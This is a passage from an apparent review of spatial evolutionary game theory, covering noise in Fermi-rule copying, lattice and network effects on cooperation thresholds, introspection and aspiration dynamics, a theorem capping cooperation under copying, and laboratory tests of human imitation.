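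Even near the peak, cooperators die out once the temptation b is slightly above 1. *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2019) gives a critical value of 1.038 at K = 0.1, and *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) gives 1.074 at K = 0.25. In the 2010 study, defectors died out only when b was below 0.942, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. At this noise level, network reciprocity thus lets cooperators coexist with defectors but not replace them.

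The payoff sums above suggest why moderate noise helps. Many contacts along a border are near ties, such as 2 against 2.1, and at K = 0.01 defectors win practically all of them. At K = 0.32, a cooperator copies a defector who leads by 0.1 with probability 0.58, and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.42, so near ties are almost even. A defector who earns 1.05 still copies a cooperator who earns 3 with probability 0.998. At K = 10 that probability is only 0.55, so cooperators lose the benefit of their large payoff leads.

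Self-play turns the near ties into clear wins for cooperators, since a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours now earns 3 against the defector's 2.1. In Szabó and Tőke's study, cooperators at K = 0.1 survived up to b = 1.847, compared with 1.038 without self-play. At K = 0.5 they survived up to 1.664 and took over completely below 1.269. A critical temptation from a lattice study therefore means little unless we know whether the study included self-play.

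Close to the threshold, the few remaining cooperators form small colonies that wander, merge, split and sometimes vanish. Szabó and Tőke found that the share of cooperators is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to a power of about 0.56. Halving the distance removes only about a third of the cooperators, so their share drops steeply just before the threshold. Simulations in this region need large lattices, because a small one can lose all its colonies by chance.

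### Why triangles matter at low noise

The kagome lattice also gives each player four neighbours, but arranges them in two triangles that meet at the player. As K falls, the critical temptation rises steadily, with no intermediate peak, and reaches 3/2 at K = 0. At these values, cooperators on the square lattice have died out.

*Cooperation in noisy case*, a 2006 follow-up by Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, explains the value 3/2 with a short calculation. Suppose three cooperators occupy one triangle and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2 and also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members defect and earn b each. At low noise, one of these defectors soon copies the cooperator at the shared corner. That corner player now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the new cooperator earns 1. The remaining defector in the triangle neighbours both of them and earns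 2b.

The newcomer may now defect again. But if the remaining defector first compares itself with the corner player, it can copy that player when 3 > 2b, or b < 3/2. The second triangle then contains only cooperators, who support one another, and the process can continue in the next triangle. On a square lattice, two neighbours of the same player are never neighbours of each other, so newcomers on two sides of a cooperator cannot support each other in this way.

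Cooperation spreads along triangles only if they share corners across the whole network. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki also built a lattice from groups of four players who are all neighbours of one another, with a single link from each player to another group. This lattice has a larger share of triangles than the kagome lattice, yet its phase diagram was almost identical to that of the square lattice.

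Vukov and colleagues compared two random networks with four neighbours per player, one made of triangles and one almost free of short loops. When the noise K was low, cooperators had a higher critical temptation on the network of triangles, but above about K = 0.4 they did better on the other network. The critical temptation on that second network peaked near K = 0.37, much as on the square lattice.

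### Thresholds in the public goods game

In the lattice public goods game, each player forms a group of five with its four neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours. Some modellers count only the payoff from the group centred on the player, and others add up the payoffs from all five. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (2002), used a single group to speed up their simulations and expected only "minor modifications" to the dynamics.

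The cooperation threshold r_c, the smallest enhancement factor at which cooperators survive, is considerably lower with five groups than with one. Szabó and Hauert found 4.526 with one group. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives 3.74 with five groups and treats that value as a benchmark for the field. The table also includes results on random networks from Takiguchi and Nemoto's *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026).

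| Network | Groups paying each player | K | r_c | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 1 | 0.001 | 5 | Flores and colleagues |
| Square lattice | 1 | 0.1 | 4.53 | Szabó and Hauert |
| Square lattice | 1 | 0.1 | about 4.6 | Szolnoki and Perc |
| Square lattice | 5 | intermediate | 3.74 | *Statistical physics of human cooperation* |
| Random, four neighbours | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | Takiguchi and Nemoto |
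| Random, four neighbours | 1 | very high | 5 | Takiguchi and Nemoto |

The two results at K = 0.1 differ slightly and come from slightly different models. Szabó and Hauert add a switching cost of 0.1 to the focal player's payoff in the Fermi formula. When two players earn the same payoff, this cost lowers the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.27.

Comparing the two ways of counting payoffs also requires converting K. Totals from five groups are roughly five times the payoffs from one, so Szolnoki and Perc treat K = 0.5 with five groups as equivalent to K = 0.1 with one. In their five-group simulations at K = 0.5, cooperators died out at r = 3.7, which agrees with the benchmark of 3.74. The gap between 3.74 and 4.5 is therefore mostly due to the groups themselves.

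The extra groups help, for example, a single cooperator that sticks out from a straight border. With r = 4 and payoffs from one group, it earns 2 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.6, and the defector beside it earns 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. With five groups, the numbers of cooperators in each player's groups add up to 12 for the cooperator and 9 for the defector, so the cooperator earns 12 × 4/5 − 5 = 4.6 and the defector earns 9 × 4/5 = 7.2. The defector still earns more, but by 0.52 per group instead of 1. The two players share only two of their groups, and the cooperator's other groups include more cooperators from the block behind it.

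The number of groups that count towards a player's payoff can change which lattice has more cooperation. Flores and colleagues found more cooperation on the kagome lattice than on the square lattice when each player's payoff came from one group. When it came from all five groups, at r = 4 and K = 0.001, cooperators made up 54 per cent of players on the square lattice and 22 per cent on the kagome lattice.

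The review reports that cooperators on the square lattice eliminate defectors only when r exceeds 5.49, even though contributing is in a player's own interest from r = 5. Takiguchi and Nemoto describe how defectors persist in the one-group game without noise. A lone defector among cooperators always earns one unit more than its neighbours, so one neighbour copies it. When r exceeds 5, each of the two defectors then earns less than the cooperators around it, and one of the two switches to cooperation. The cluster alternates between one and two defectors and moves across the network "like an inchworm". A cluster disappears only when it merges with another, so one always remains.

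### How the public goods threshold depends on noise

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, varied the noise level K in a model where each player collects payoffs from all of its groups. With groups of two, the square lattice again had an optimal noise level, and the threshold returned to its well-mixed value at both extremes of K. With groups of five, there was no optimum, and the threshold fell steadily as K approached zero. Moving from pairs to larger groups had the same effect on the honeycomb lattice and on random networks. On the triangular lattice, the threshold fell steadily as K approached zero even with pairs.

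They attribute this to indirect links between players. Two neighbours of the same player are not neighbours of each other on the square lattice, but they belong to the same group and so affect each other's payoffs. Sharing a group therefore has the same effect as adding triangles to the network.

When a player's payoff comes only from its own group, it depends on nobody beyond the player's four neighbours, and these indirect links are missing. The low-noise results then resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. On the square lattice, Flores and colleagues found no cooperation below r = 5 at K = 0.001, although cooperators survive from about r = 4.5 at K = 0.1. On the kagome lattice, cooperators survived at low noise from r = 2.5.

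At K = 0 only the order of payoffs matters, so the one-group public goods game with r between 2.5 and 5 is the same process as the weak prisoner's dilemma with b between 1 and 1.5. In both games, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has at least one more cooperating neighbour.

This equivalence also reveals a disagreement about random networks. Takiguchi and Nemoto report that cooperators survive on these networks at K = 0 from r = 2.5, in both their simulations and their equations, while Vukov and colleagues found that the critical temptation falls to 1 as K approaches zero. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Takiguchi and Nemoto ran 100,000 players for 5,000 steps in most cases, while Vukov and colleagues used up to four million players and a million steps near the threshold, and warned that results at low K depend on network size. Zero noise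 may also lead to a different outcome than very small noise.

The well-mixed threshold, with which all these values are compared, depends on how the groups are formed. Flores and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population by drawing each player's group afresh from the whole population, and cooperators survived only if r exceeded 5. When they instead placed the two players being compared in each other's groups, cooperators died out at any r if payoffs came from one group, because the defector always benefited from the cooperator's contribution. If payoffs came from five groups, there was again a finite threshold, which was above 5.

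### Updating one at a time or together

The procedures above update one player at a time (asynchronously). In a synchronous simulation, all players compare payoffs and switch at the same time. Huberman and Glance showed in 1993 that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's lattice games vanished under asynchronous updating. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) places that game in a region where the update order matters. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of many games and rules, concludes that such effects are "the exception rather than the rule".

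The lattice public goods game may be one of the exceptions. *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (2007) reports that at r = 4.8, with equally active players, cooperation peaked at an intermediate noise level under both update orders. In other cases, high noise suppressed cooperation under synchronous updating, while under asynchronous updating cooperation was lowest at an intermediate noise level. A baseline that updates players one at a time is therefore not a safe comparison for a learning model that updates them all together.

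### Weak selection and the choice of rule

Under weak selection, a network can help cooperators in the death-first version of the Moran process, but in the birth-first version selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out the death-first condition for a game in which a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, who receives a benefit b. If every player has k neighbours, and the neighbours of a dead player compete for its site in proportion to their fitness, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. On a square lattice, where k = 4, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

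The Fermi rule at high K resembles the birth-first version. Takiguchi and Nemoto prove that on an infinite random network the public goods threshold approaches r = 5, the group size, so the network gives cooperators no advantage. Cooperators still form clusters, but only through nearly random copying. Averaged over all neighbouring pairs of a cooperator and a defector, the two then have the same number of cooperating neighbours. The cooperator has more cooperators among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, and these effects cancel exactly. The payoff comparison then depends only on the return on the cooperator's own contribution, r/5 − 1, which is positive only above r = 5. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the defector earns more whenever b > 1, because the two have equal numbers of cooperating neighbours.

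When death comes before reproduction, the players competing for the empty site are two steps apart. A defector is therefore not a neighbour of the cooperator it competes with, so the benefit of clustering is not cancelled.

At stronger selection, several copying rules give similar results. *Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games* (2021) compares four other update rules on a square lattice and finds very similar phase diagrams for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except under unconditional imitation, the rule used in Nowak and May's model.

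Rules that do not involve copying give different results. Szabó and colleagues (2010) let players update by introspection, using the same curve and K = 0.25. Cooperators never died out, and about 23 per cent of players still cooperated at very high temptation. This result depends on the weak prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator among defectors loses nothing, and cooperation declines if S is negative. Szabó and colleagues also tried a rule under which two neighbours change strategies together to raise their joint payoff. Above b = 1.41, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern.

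A small change to the copying rule can change how much a population cooperates. Szolnoki and Chen gave players intermediate strategies, where each strategy was a probability of cooperating, and let a player move only one small step towards its role model's strategy. At b = 1.2, where ordinary copying leads to universal defection, the population settled on a single strategy of cooperating about 40 per cent of the time. When players instead moved one step beyond the role model's strategy, the result was not notably different from that of ordinary copying.

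### Letting update rules compete

Modellers normally give every player the same fixed K, but Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) let K evolve in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*. Each player had its own K, drawn at the start from a set of up to 200 values, usually between 0.001 and 2. When a player compared itself with a neighbour, separate random draws determined whether it copied the neighbour's strategy and whether it copied the neighbour's K.

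On the square lattice, one value of K spread to the whole population even while cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. This value was close, but not equal, to the one that gives the most cooperation. On the kagome lattice, the lowest available K prevailed when b was above 1.182, as expected from that lattice's phase diagram. When b was below 1.182, the K that prevailed was clearly above zero.

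This gives some support to studying intermediate noise on a square lattice, since players who copy successful neighbours reach it without the modeller setting it. But only Fermi rules competed, so the result cannot show that players would prefer the Fermi rule to learning or introspection. The result also depended on including some starting values of K at which cooperators can survive. Otherwise everyone soon defected and earned nothing, and K drifted at random. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people on a lattice copy in this way.

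### Fermi and replicator updating on irregular networks

How payoffs are calculated matters even more on irregular networks, where players have different numbers of neighbours. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have far more links than other players and can collect very large total payoffs. Dividing each player's total by its number of neighbours drastically reduces cooperation, and Szolnoki and Chen note that cooperators then cannot survive when b is 1.1 or higher.

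In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, Pereda and Muller (2026) compared the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 with a replicator rule. In its usual form, a replicator rule has players copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma, modified so that cooperators with watchful neighbours offer defectors a smaller temptation. The networks had 1,000 players, who all updated simultaneously. For each rule, they varied the temptation and the threshold for becoming watchful, and averaged 100 runs at each combination.

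The share of cooperators under the Fermi and replicator rules differed by an average of 0.13 on a scale-free network with 16 neighbours per player on average, and by 0.09 on one with four. On networks with randomly placed links, the differences were 0.10 and 0.07. The two rules produced phase diagrams of the same general shape, but neither consistently produced more cooperation. On the denser scale-free network, the Fermi rule gave more cooperation up to about b = 1.4, and the replicator rule gave more from about 1.5. If a learning model's share of cooperators differs from a Fermi baseline by 0.1 on such a network, the difference is therefore no larger than another copying rule might produce.

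The two rules differed by much more than these averages close to the point where cooperation collapses. On the denser random network, the difference reached 0.86 at one combination of settings, because cooperation had already collapsed under one rule but not under the other.

Some averages also combine two distinct outcomes. On the denser scale-free network, Pereda and Muller ran 200 simulations at the settings where results varied most. More than 80 per cent of players were cooperating at the end of 115 runs, and fewer than 20 per cent were at the end of another 83. Only two runs ended in between, so hardly any population finished near the average level of cooperation.

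## A public goods game in which copying holds cooperation below one half

The Fermi and replicator rules that Pereda and Muller compared on networks both have players copy others who earn more. Foster and colleagues compared copying with rules that don't use other players' payoffs. They proved that in a public goods game where the whole population shares a single pot, copying keeps average cooperation at or below one half, even when r is so high that every player would gain by contributing.

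### A single shared pot

Each of the N players either contributes or pays nothing, and players may differ in how much they contribute. If player i's contribution is α_i, its payoff is:

cooperator: (r/N) · (sum of all contributions) − α_i

defector: (r/N) · (sum of all contributions)

The first term is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of the difference between any two payoffs. A defector therefore earns more than a cooperator by the amount the cooperator contributed, whatever r is. Since the Fermi rule uses only payoff differences, it produces the same amount of cooperation at r = 2 as at r = 200.

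Suppose there are four players, each contribution is 1, and r = 6. Every unit contributed then returns 6/4 = 1.5 to each player.

| Number of cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | – | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| A defector earns | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | – |

A defector that starts to cooperate always gains 0.5, because it also raises the number of cooperators by one. Its payoff goes from 0 to 0.5, for example, or from 1.5 to 2. But the Fermi rule compares two players' payoffs at the same moment, when a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator. At β = 1, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.73, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.27. A cooperator that copies a defector lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and each of the other three players' payoffs by 1.5.

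Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe the same effect and call defection under these conditions an act of spite, because it lowers the defector's own payoff but lowers everyone else's by more. The fixation formula for a constant payoff lead gives a single cooperator among the four players a 0.03 probability of taking over at β = 1, compared with 0.25 under pure drift.

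### The ceiling theorem

Foster and colleagues call a rule "purely extrinsic" if the probability of switching to an action depends only on what players currently earn. This probability must not fall when players already using the action earn more, and must not rise when anyone else earns more, including the player who may switch. The rule must also have no built-in preference for either action. Both the Fermi rule and the Moran process are purely extrinsic.

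Under a "purely intrinsic" rule, a player ignores everyone else's payoff and is less likely to switch the more it currently earns. Introspection is one such rule. Another is aspiration dynamics, in which a player compares its payoff with a target. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already made a similar distinction between imitation and self-evaluation rules in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*.

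The theorem applies to purely extrinsic rules in games with two actions, under these conditions:

- Whenever both actions are in use, the lowest-earning defector earns more than the highest-earning cooperator.
- Mutation is equally likely to lead to cooperation and to defection.
- If everyone earned the same, the amount would not matter, and having more cooperators now could not lead to fewer after the next step.

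The long-run average share of cooperators is then at most one half. Mutation is needed because without it a copying population ends in fixation, and its final state depends on where it started.

The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which all payoffs are equal.

1. Take any mixed population and give everyone the payoff of the lowest-earning defector. Cooperators now earn more than before, and defectors earn the same or less. Switches to cooperation therefore become at least as likely as before, and switches to defection become no more likely.
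2. When payoffs are equal, only their names distinguish the two actions. Swapping the names changes nothing, so in the long run players cooperate half the time.
3. Start both populations with the same players cooperating, and link their random draws so that anyone who cooperates in the real population also cooperates in the imaginary one. Step 1 and the last condition above ensure that such a link is possible at every step. The real population then never has more cooperators than the imaginary one, so its long-run average cannot exceed one half.

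The condition on payoffs holds for any public goods game with a single pot, at any r. It also holds for the 20-player prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, where defectors earn 21 points more than cooperators at every mixture. The theorem does not cover the stag hunt or the snowdrift game, because in those games cooperators earn more than defectors at some mixtures.

The Fermi rule usually gives much less cooperation than the upper limit of one half. In the four-player example with β = 1, if an updating player mutates to cooperation with probability 0.05 and to defection with probability 0.05, the long-run share of cooperators is 17 per cent. The share approaches 50 per cent as β approaches zero, and falls to about 5 per cent as β grows without limit.

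Foster and colleagues also calculated exact long-run averages for populations of two to eight players. They varied r from 1/2 to 3N/2 and β from 0 to 2, along with the size of contributions and the mutation rate. Cooperation did not exceed one half in any of the 28,000 combinations for the Fermi rule or the 28,000 for the Moran process. The theorem guarantees this result, so it mainly serves to check the calculations. Cooperation also stayed at or below one half under both rules in simulations with up to 100 players.

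Cooperation stays below one half under both rules, but r has no effect on it under the Fermi rule. Under the Moran process, cooperation generally rises towards one half as r increases, because a larger pot adds the same amount to everyone's payoff and this weakens selection.

### Introspection

Under introspection, the payoff that a player would have earned from its other action takes the place of the role model's payoff in the Fermi formula. A randomly chosen player switches with probability

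1 / (1 + exp[β(current payoff − payoff from the other action)])

By contributing, player i adds r·α_i to the pot and gets back r·α_i/N, so its net gain is α_i(r/N − 1). This gain does not depend on what the others do. Games with this property are called additive, and Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, derive an exact solution for them. If each kind of mutation has probability μ, player i cooperates in the long run with probability

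p_i = (1 − 2μ) / (1 + exp[β·α_i(1 − r/N)]) + μ

In the long run, each player i cooperates independently with probability p_i, and the average of these probabilities gives the share of cooperators. Each p_i crosses one half exactly at r = N, for any β above zero and any μ below one half.

In the four-player example with β = 1 and μ = 0.05, introspection gives 61 per cent cooperation at r = 6. The average payoff in this game is r − 1 times the share of cooperators, so it is about 3.1, compared with 0.8 under the Fermi rule. As β grows without limit, cooperation under introspection rises to 95 per cent.

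In the parameter sweep, introspection led to more than 50 per cent cooperation in 90 per cent of the combinations with r above N, and in none with r below N. The other 10 per cent had β = 0, where payoffs have no influence. Over the whole sweep, introspection led to more than 50 per cent cooperation in 36 per cent of combinations, but this share mostly reflects how many of the chosen values of r were above N.

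When r is between 1 and N, the game is a social dilemma and cooperation stays below one half under introspection too, though the two kinds of rule can still give very different amounts of it. In the four-player example at r = 2, introspection gives 39 per cent cooperation and the Fermi rule still gives 17 per cent. The rules fall on opposite sides of one half only when r exceeds N and players have no selfish reason to defect.

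The direction of the difference below N also depends on the copying rule. Foster and colleagues mixed introspective players with players who follow the Moran process in a population of eight. When r was above N, enough introspective players raised cooperation above one half, and more were needed when selection in the Moran process was stronger. When r was below N, adding introspective players reduced cooperation.

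Copying suits this game even less when players differ. In an example from the companion paper, three players contribute 1, 2 and 3 units, which are multiplied by 1, 3 and 9 respectively. At β = 2 and μ = 0.1, they cooperate with probabilities 0.27, 0.5 and 0.9 under introspection. The third player gains 6 by contributing, because its 3 units become 27 and it receives a third of them. Under the Fermi rule, however, it earns 3 less than any defector when it cooperates, and copies a defector with probability 0.998 if it compares itself with one. This probability is the highest of the three players', even though the third player's contributions are the most productive.

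Biased mutation can raise cooperation above one half under either kind of rule. If mutation leads to cooperation with probability 0.25 and to defection with probability 0.05, then with four players, β = 1 and r = 2, introspective players cooperate 51 per cent of the time, although cooperating lowers their payoff by 0.5. Copying players at β = 0 would cooperate 83 per cent of the time, because copying then favours neither action and the two mutation rates determine the average. A comparison with a Fermi baseline therefore requires the same mutation, or the same random exploration, in both models.

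### Aspiration

An aspiring player compares its payoff with a target, A, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(current payoff − A)])

The player knows only whether it is satisfied, so it switches actions without evidence that the other will bring a higher payoff. Foster and colleagues nevertheless found that cooperation under aspiration, as under introspection, exceeds one half in 90 per cent of combinations with r above N. When r exceeds N, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating if the other players' actions stay the same, so it is less likely to switch away from cooperation than from defection.

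The effect is smaller than under introspection, as the four-player example with β = 1 and μ = 0.05 shows.

| Rule | Cooperation at r = 2 | Cooperation at r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 17% | 17% |
| Introspection | 39% | 61% |
| Aspiration, A = 1 | 46% | 56% |

At r = 6, raising the target to 5 lowers cooperation from 56 to 52 per cent, because nearly everyone is then dissatisfied and switches often, whether they are cooperating or defecting. In the simulations at r = 1.3N, cooperation under the aspiration rule was only just above one half, and the margin narrowed as the population grew.

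Aspiration does not favour cooperation more than copying in every game. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, studied groups drawn at random from a larger population under weak selection, where the target has no effect on which action is more common. Let a_k be what a cooperator earns when k of its d − 1 co-players cooperate, and b_k what a defector earns. Cooperation is the more common action if the following sum over k is positive:

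copying: Σ (a_k − b_k)

aspiration: Σ C(d − 1, k) · (a_k − b_k)

Here C(d − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d − 1 co-players. Under weak selection, aspiring players switch almost at random and independently of one another, so groups with about half cooperators are the most common and carry the most weight. In the ordinary public goods game, a_k − b_k is the same for every k, so both conditions reduce to r > d.

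The two conditions differ in a game where everyone earns nothing unless a minimum number of players contribute. With ten players and a minimum of seven, copying favours cooperation if r exceeds 3, and aspiration does so if r exceeds 0.73. But in a five-player snowdrift game, copying favours cooperation if the benefit is more than 2.3 times the cost, and aspiration does so if it is more than 6.2 times the cost.

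### Smaller groups and lattices

The factor r cancels completely only if everyone is in the same group. Suppose instead that groups of n players form at random from a well-mixed population of N, and that each contribution is 1. A cooperator then benefits from its own contribution in every group it joins, while a given defector is in the same group only some of the time. The average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors is

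(r/n) · (N − n)/(N − 1) − 1

If n = N, the term with r is zero and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators. Otherwise, cooperators earn more on average when r exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), the condition that Hauert and McAvoy give for selection to favour cooperation. For groups of five, this threshold is 5.2 in a population of 100, 6.3 in a population of 20 and 9 in a population of 10. Defectors still earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, but cooperators are more often in groups with many cooperators.

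On a lattice, the difference between players' groups is larger and persists over time. Suppose a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors, and each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. The numbers of cooperators in a border cooperator's five groups add up to 18, and those in the opposite defector's groups add up to 7. At r = 4, the cooperator earns 18 × 4/5 − 5 = 9.4 and the defector earns 7 × 4/5 = 5.6. The theorem's condition on payoffs therefore fails, and the defector will probably copy the cooperator. The cooperator's lead, 11r/5 − 5, now depends on r and is positive when r is above about 2.3.

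Cooperators need a higher r than this to survive, because borders do not stay straight. Szolnoki and Chen (2021), in *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, multiply all payoffs by 0.266 and leave K at 0.5, which is the same as raising K to about 1.9. This raises the threshold from the usual 3.74 to 4.33.

Under very weak selection, a network no longer helps cooperation. Zhou and colleagues found that pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in a two-player game with a fixed cost and benefit, whatever the network and however often each pair interacts. The network does not affect aspiration dynamics in this limit either. Under these dynamics, cooperation is more common than defection if R + S > T + P, which no prisoner's dilemma satisfies. Zhou and colleagues found an exception when defectors have a higher target than cooperators,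 but with the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), the difference must be more than 1.

### One curve, different comparisons

All these rules use the Fermi curve, so a paper that mentions a "Fermi function" does not necessarily describe copying. For example, *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* puts a player's own forgone payoff into the curve. The table shows what happens in the four-player game at r = 6 and β = 1 when two players cooperate and a defector, who earns 3, reconsiders its action.

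| Rule | What the defector compares | Probability of choosing cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, with a cooperator as role model | its 3 with the cooperator's 2 | 0.27 |
| Introspection or logit response | its 3 with the 3.5 it would earn by cooperating | 0.62 |
| Aspiration, A = 1 | its 3 with 1 | 0.12 |
| Aspiration, A = 5 | its 3 with 5 | 0.88 |
| Softmax choice | its learned values for the two actions | 0.62 if the values are accurate |

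Introspection and the logit rule differ only when there are more than two actions. With more than two, an introspective player compares its current action with one randomly drawn alternative, while a logit player weighs all its actions at once. As β grows without limit, a logit player always picks the action that has the highest payoff against the others' current choices, which economists call a best response.

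Softmax choice is common in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimated value Q for each action and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + exp[β(Q_D − Q_C)])

If the learner's estimates, Q_C and Q_D, are accurate averages of immediate payoffs against the same behaviour by others, Q_C exceeds Q_D by 0.5 in this game and the learner cooperates with probability 0.62. That is more cooperation than under the Fermi baseline, but an introspective player with no memory would cooperate just as often. To find out what learning adds when r is above N, a modeller would need introspection as a second baseline.

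The rules also differ in what players must know. An aspiring player needs only its own payoff and a target. Zhou and colleagues compare the aspiration rule to reinforcement learning, in which satisfying actions are more likely to be repeated, but their aspiring players do not build up a preference for an action over time. A softmax learner needs a record of its past payoffs. An introspective player needs no record, but it must work out what its other action would have earned.

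Evaluating a new strategy is easy in a single round of the public goods game, where a player needs to know only r, the group size and its own contribution. It is harder in a repeated game, where a change of strategy also changes how the other player responds. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* applies introspection to pairs who play 20 rounds. The focal player draws a new strategy, which specifies a contribution for every possible previous contribution by its partner. To evaluate this strategy, the player must know how its partner would have responded throughout the 20 rounds.

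## Laboratory tests of whether people copy higher earners

Experimenters have tested whether people update their choices as the Fermi rule assumes by having them take the place of the simulated players. Participants play a social dilemma for real money over many rounds, usually with the same few neighbours, and choose freely. The experimenters then look for a rule that describes the recorded choices.

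### Four hundred students on small lattices

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) recruited 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a virtual 4×4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all four. A cooperator earned 30 cents from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from a defecting one. A defector earned 40 cents from each cooperating neighbour and 10 cents from each defecting one.

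After every round, a display showed players their own choice and payoff and those of each neighbour, which is all the information the Fermi rule requires. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same throughout, and in the other 10 the program reshuffled the players after each round. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both treatments and then declined. Fixed neighbours made no significant difference, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

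A simulated player compares itself with a random neighbour, but an experimenter cannot see which neighbour a person is comparing themselves with. Traulsen and colleagues therefore assumed that people compared themselves with the highest-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. People were more likely to switch the more that neighbour had earned relative to them, and the best-fitting Fermi curve had β = 1.20, with an error of 0.25.

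The paper gives payoffs in euros. If β is also measured per euro, a player copies a neighbour who is one euro ahead with probability 0.77 and one who is one euro behind with probability 0.23. The noise K is then 0.83 euros, nearly three times the reward R for mutual cooperation. This corresponds to K = 2.8 in the lattice games with R = 1, far above the value of about 0.32 that helps cooperators most on a square lattice.

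People also switched strategies when none of their neighbours used the other one. Defectors surrounded by four defectors started cooperating in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in 28 per cent of 45 cases. Under the Fermi rule, neither switch can happen unless the modeller adds mutation. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, a 2023 review, notes that much theoretical work has concentrated on low mutation rates.

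Cooperators and defectors also followed different curves. When the neighbour's payoff equalled their own, cooperators switched with probability 0.53 and defectors with 0.31, according to the separate fits, whereas the Fermi rule gives 0.5 for both.

In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment, Helbing and Yu (2010) pointed out that the switching probability jumps where the payoff difference changes sign, and suggested risk aversion as a possible reason. The separate curves suggest a simpler explanation. Neighbours who are ahead are usually defectors and those behind are usually cooperators, so the jump may only reflect that cooperators switch more readily than defectors.

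Helbing and Yu also found a possible reason for the frequent random switching. In their simulations of the 25 rounds, players who sometimes chose at random earned more on average than players who always imitated the best neighbour.

### The figure of 62 per cent

The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues cites this experiment as evidence that people make about 62 per cent of their strategic choices by imitation. In the experiment, that figure applies only to the start of the game and to "imitate the best", the deterministic rule from Nowak and May's lattice model.

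At the start, 38 per cent of choices did not fit this rule, and that share fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round. On the fitted curve, it was about 16 per cent by the end and averaged about 25 per cent over the whole game.

These percentages don't measure how often people copied, because a player who chooses between two actions at random will pick the one that copying would produce half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this in their model of the data. If 38 per cent of choices at the start of the game were random misses, another 38 per cent were random hits, leaving 24 per cent for imitation. The same calculation gives 69 per cent by the end of the game.

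The count also includes cases where a player had made the same choice as all four neighbours and then kept to it. Based on the switching rates above, there were roughly 1,080 of these, or a quarter of all the choices that fitted the rule.

### Why defectors look like copiers

With these payoffs, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector only when all of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate and all of the defector's other neighbours defect. The cooperator then earns 90 cents and the defector 70. Defection is therefore almost always the highest-earning action a player can see, so someone who defects out of calculation, mistrust or habit appears to be copying their highest-earning neighbour.

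In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the choices of the same 400 students. The share of choices that matched the best neighbour's action was almost identical to the share of defections.

The Fermi curve has the same problem, because people who never look at a payoff could produce much the same curve. In the groups with fixed neighbours, players had just cooperated in 27 per cent of the cases in which they chose again. If everyone cooperates with probability 0.27 in each round and ignores everyone else, players who have just cooperated switch with probability 0.73, and players who have just defected switch with probability 0.27. If cooperators are also scattered at random, a defector earns on average 70 cents more than a neighbouring cooperator. A Fermi curve through these two points has β = 1.4 per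 euro, though the spread of payoffs around the average would lower the fitted value somewhat. Traulsen and colleagues obtained 1.15, with an error of 0.23, when they used the average payoff of the neighbours who had made the opposite choice.

Such people would not, however, produce a rising curve among cooperators alone or among defectors alone. The students did, with β = 0.67 for cooperators and 0.99 for defectors, so something about their neighbours affected their choices. This may have been the neighbours' actions rather than their earnings. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, and so is usually far behind the highest-earning defector. Cooperators who then defect may be copying that defector's success or reacting to their neighbours' defection.

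### Reshuffling the players

One test for copying keeps each player's sequence of choices but moves the players to random places on the lattice. Most of a player's new neighbours are then people that player never saw, so any match with the best neighbour's action is a coincidence.

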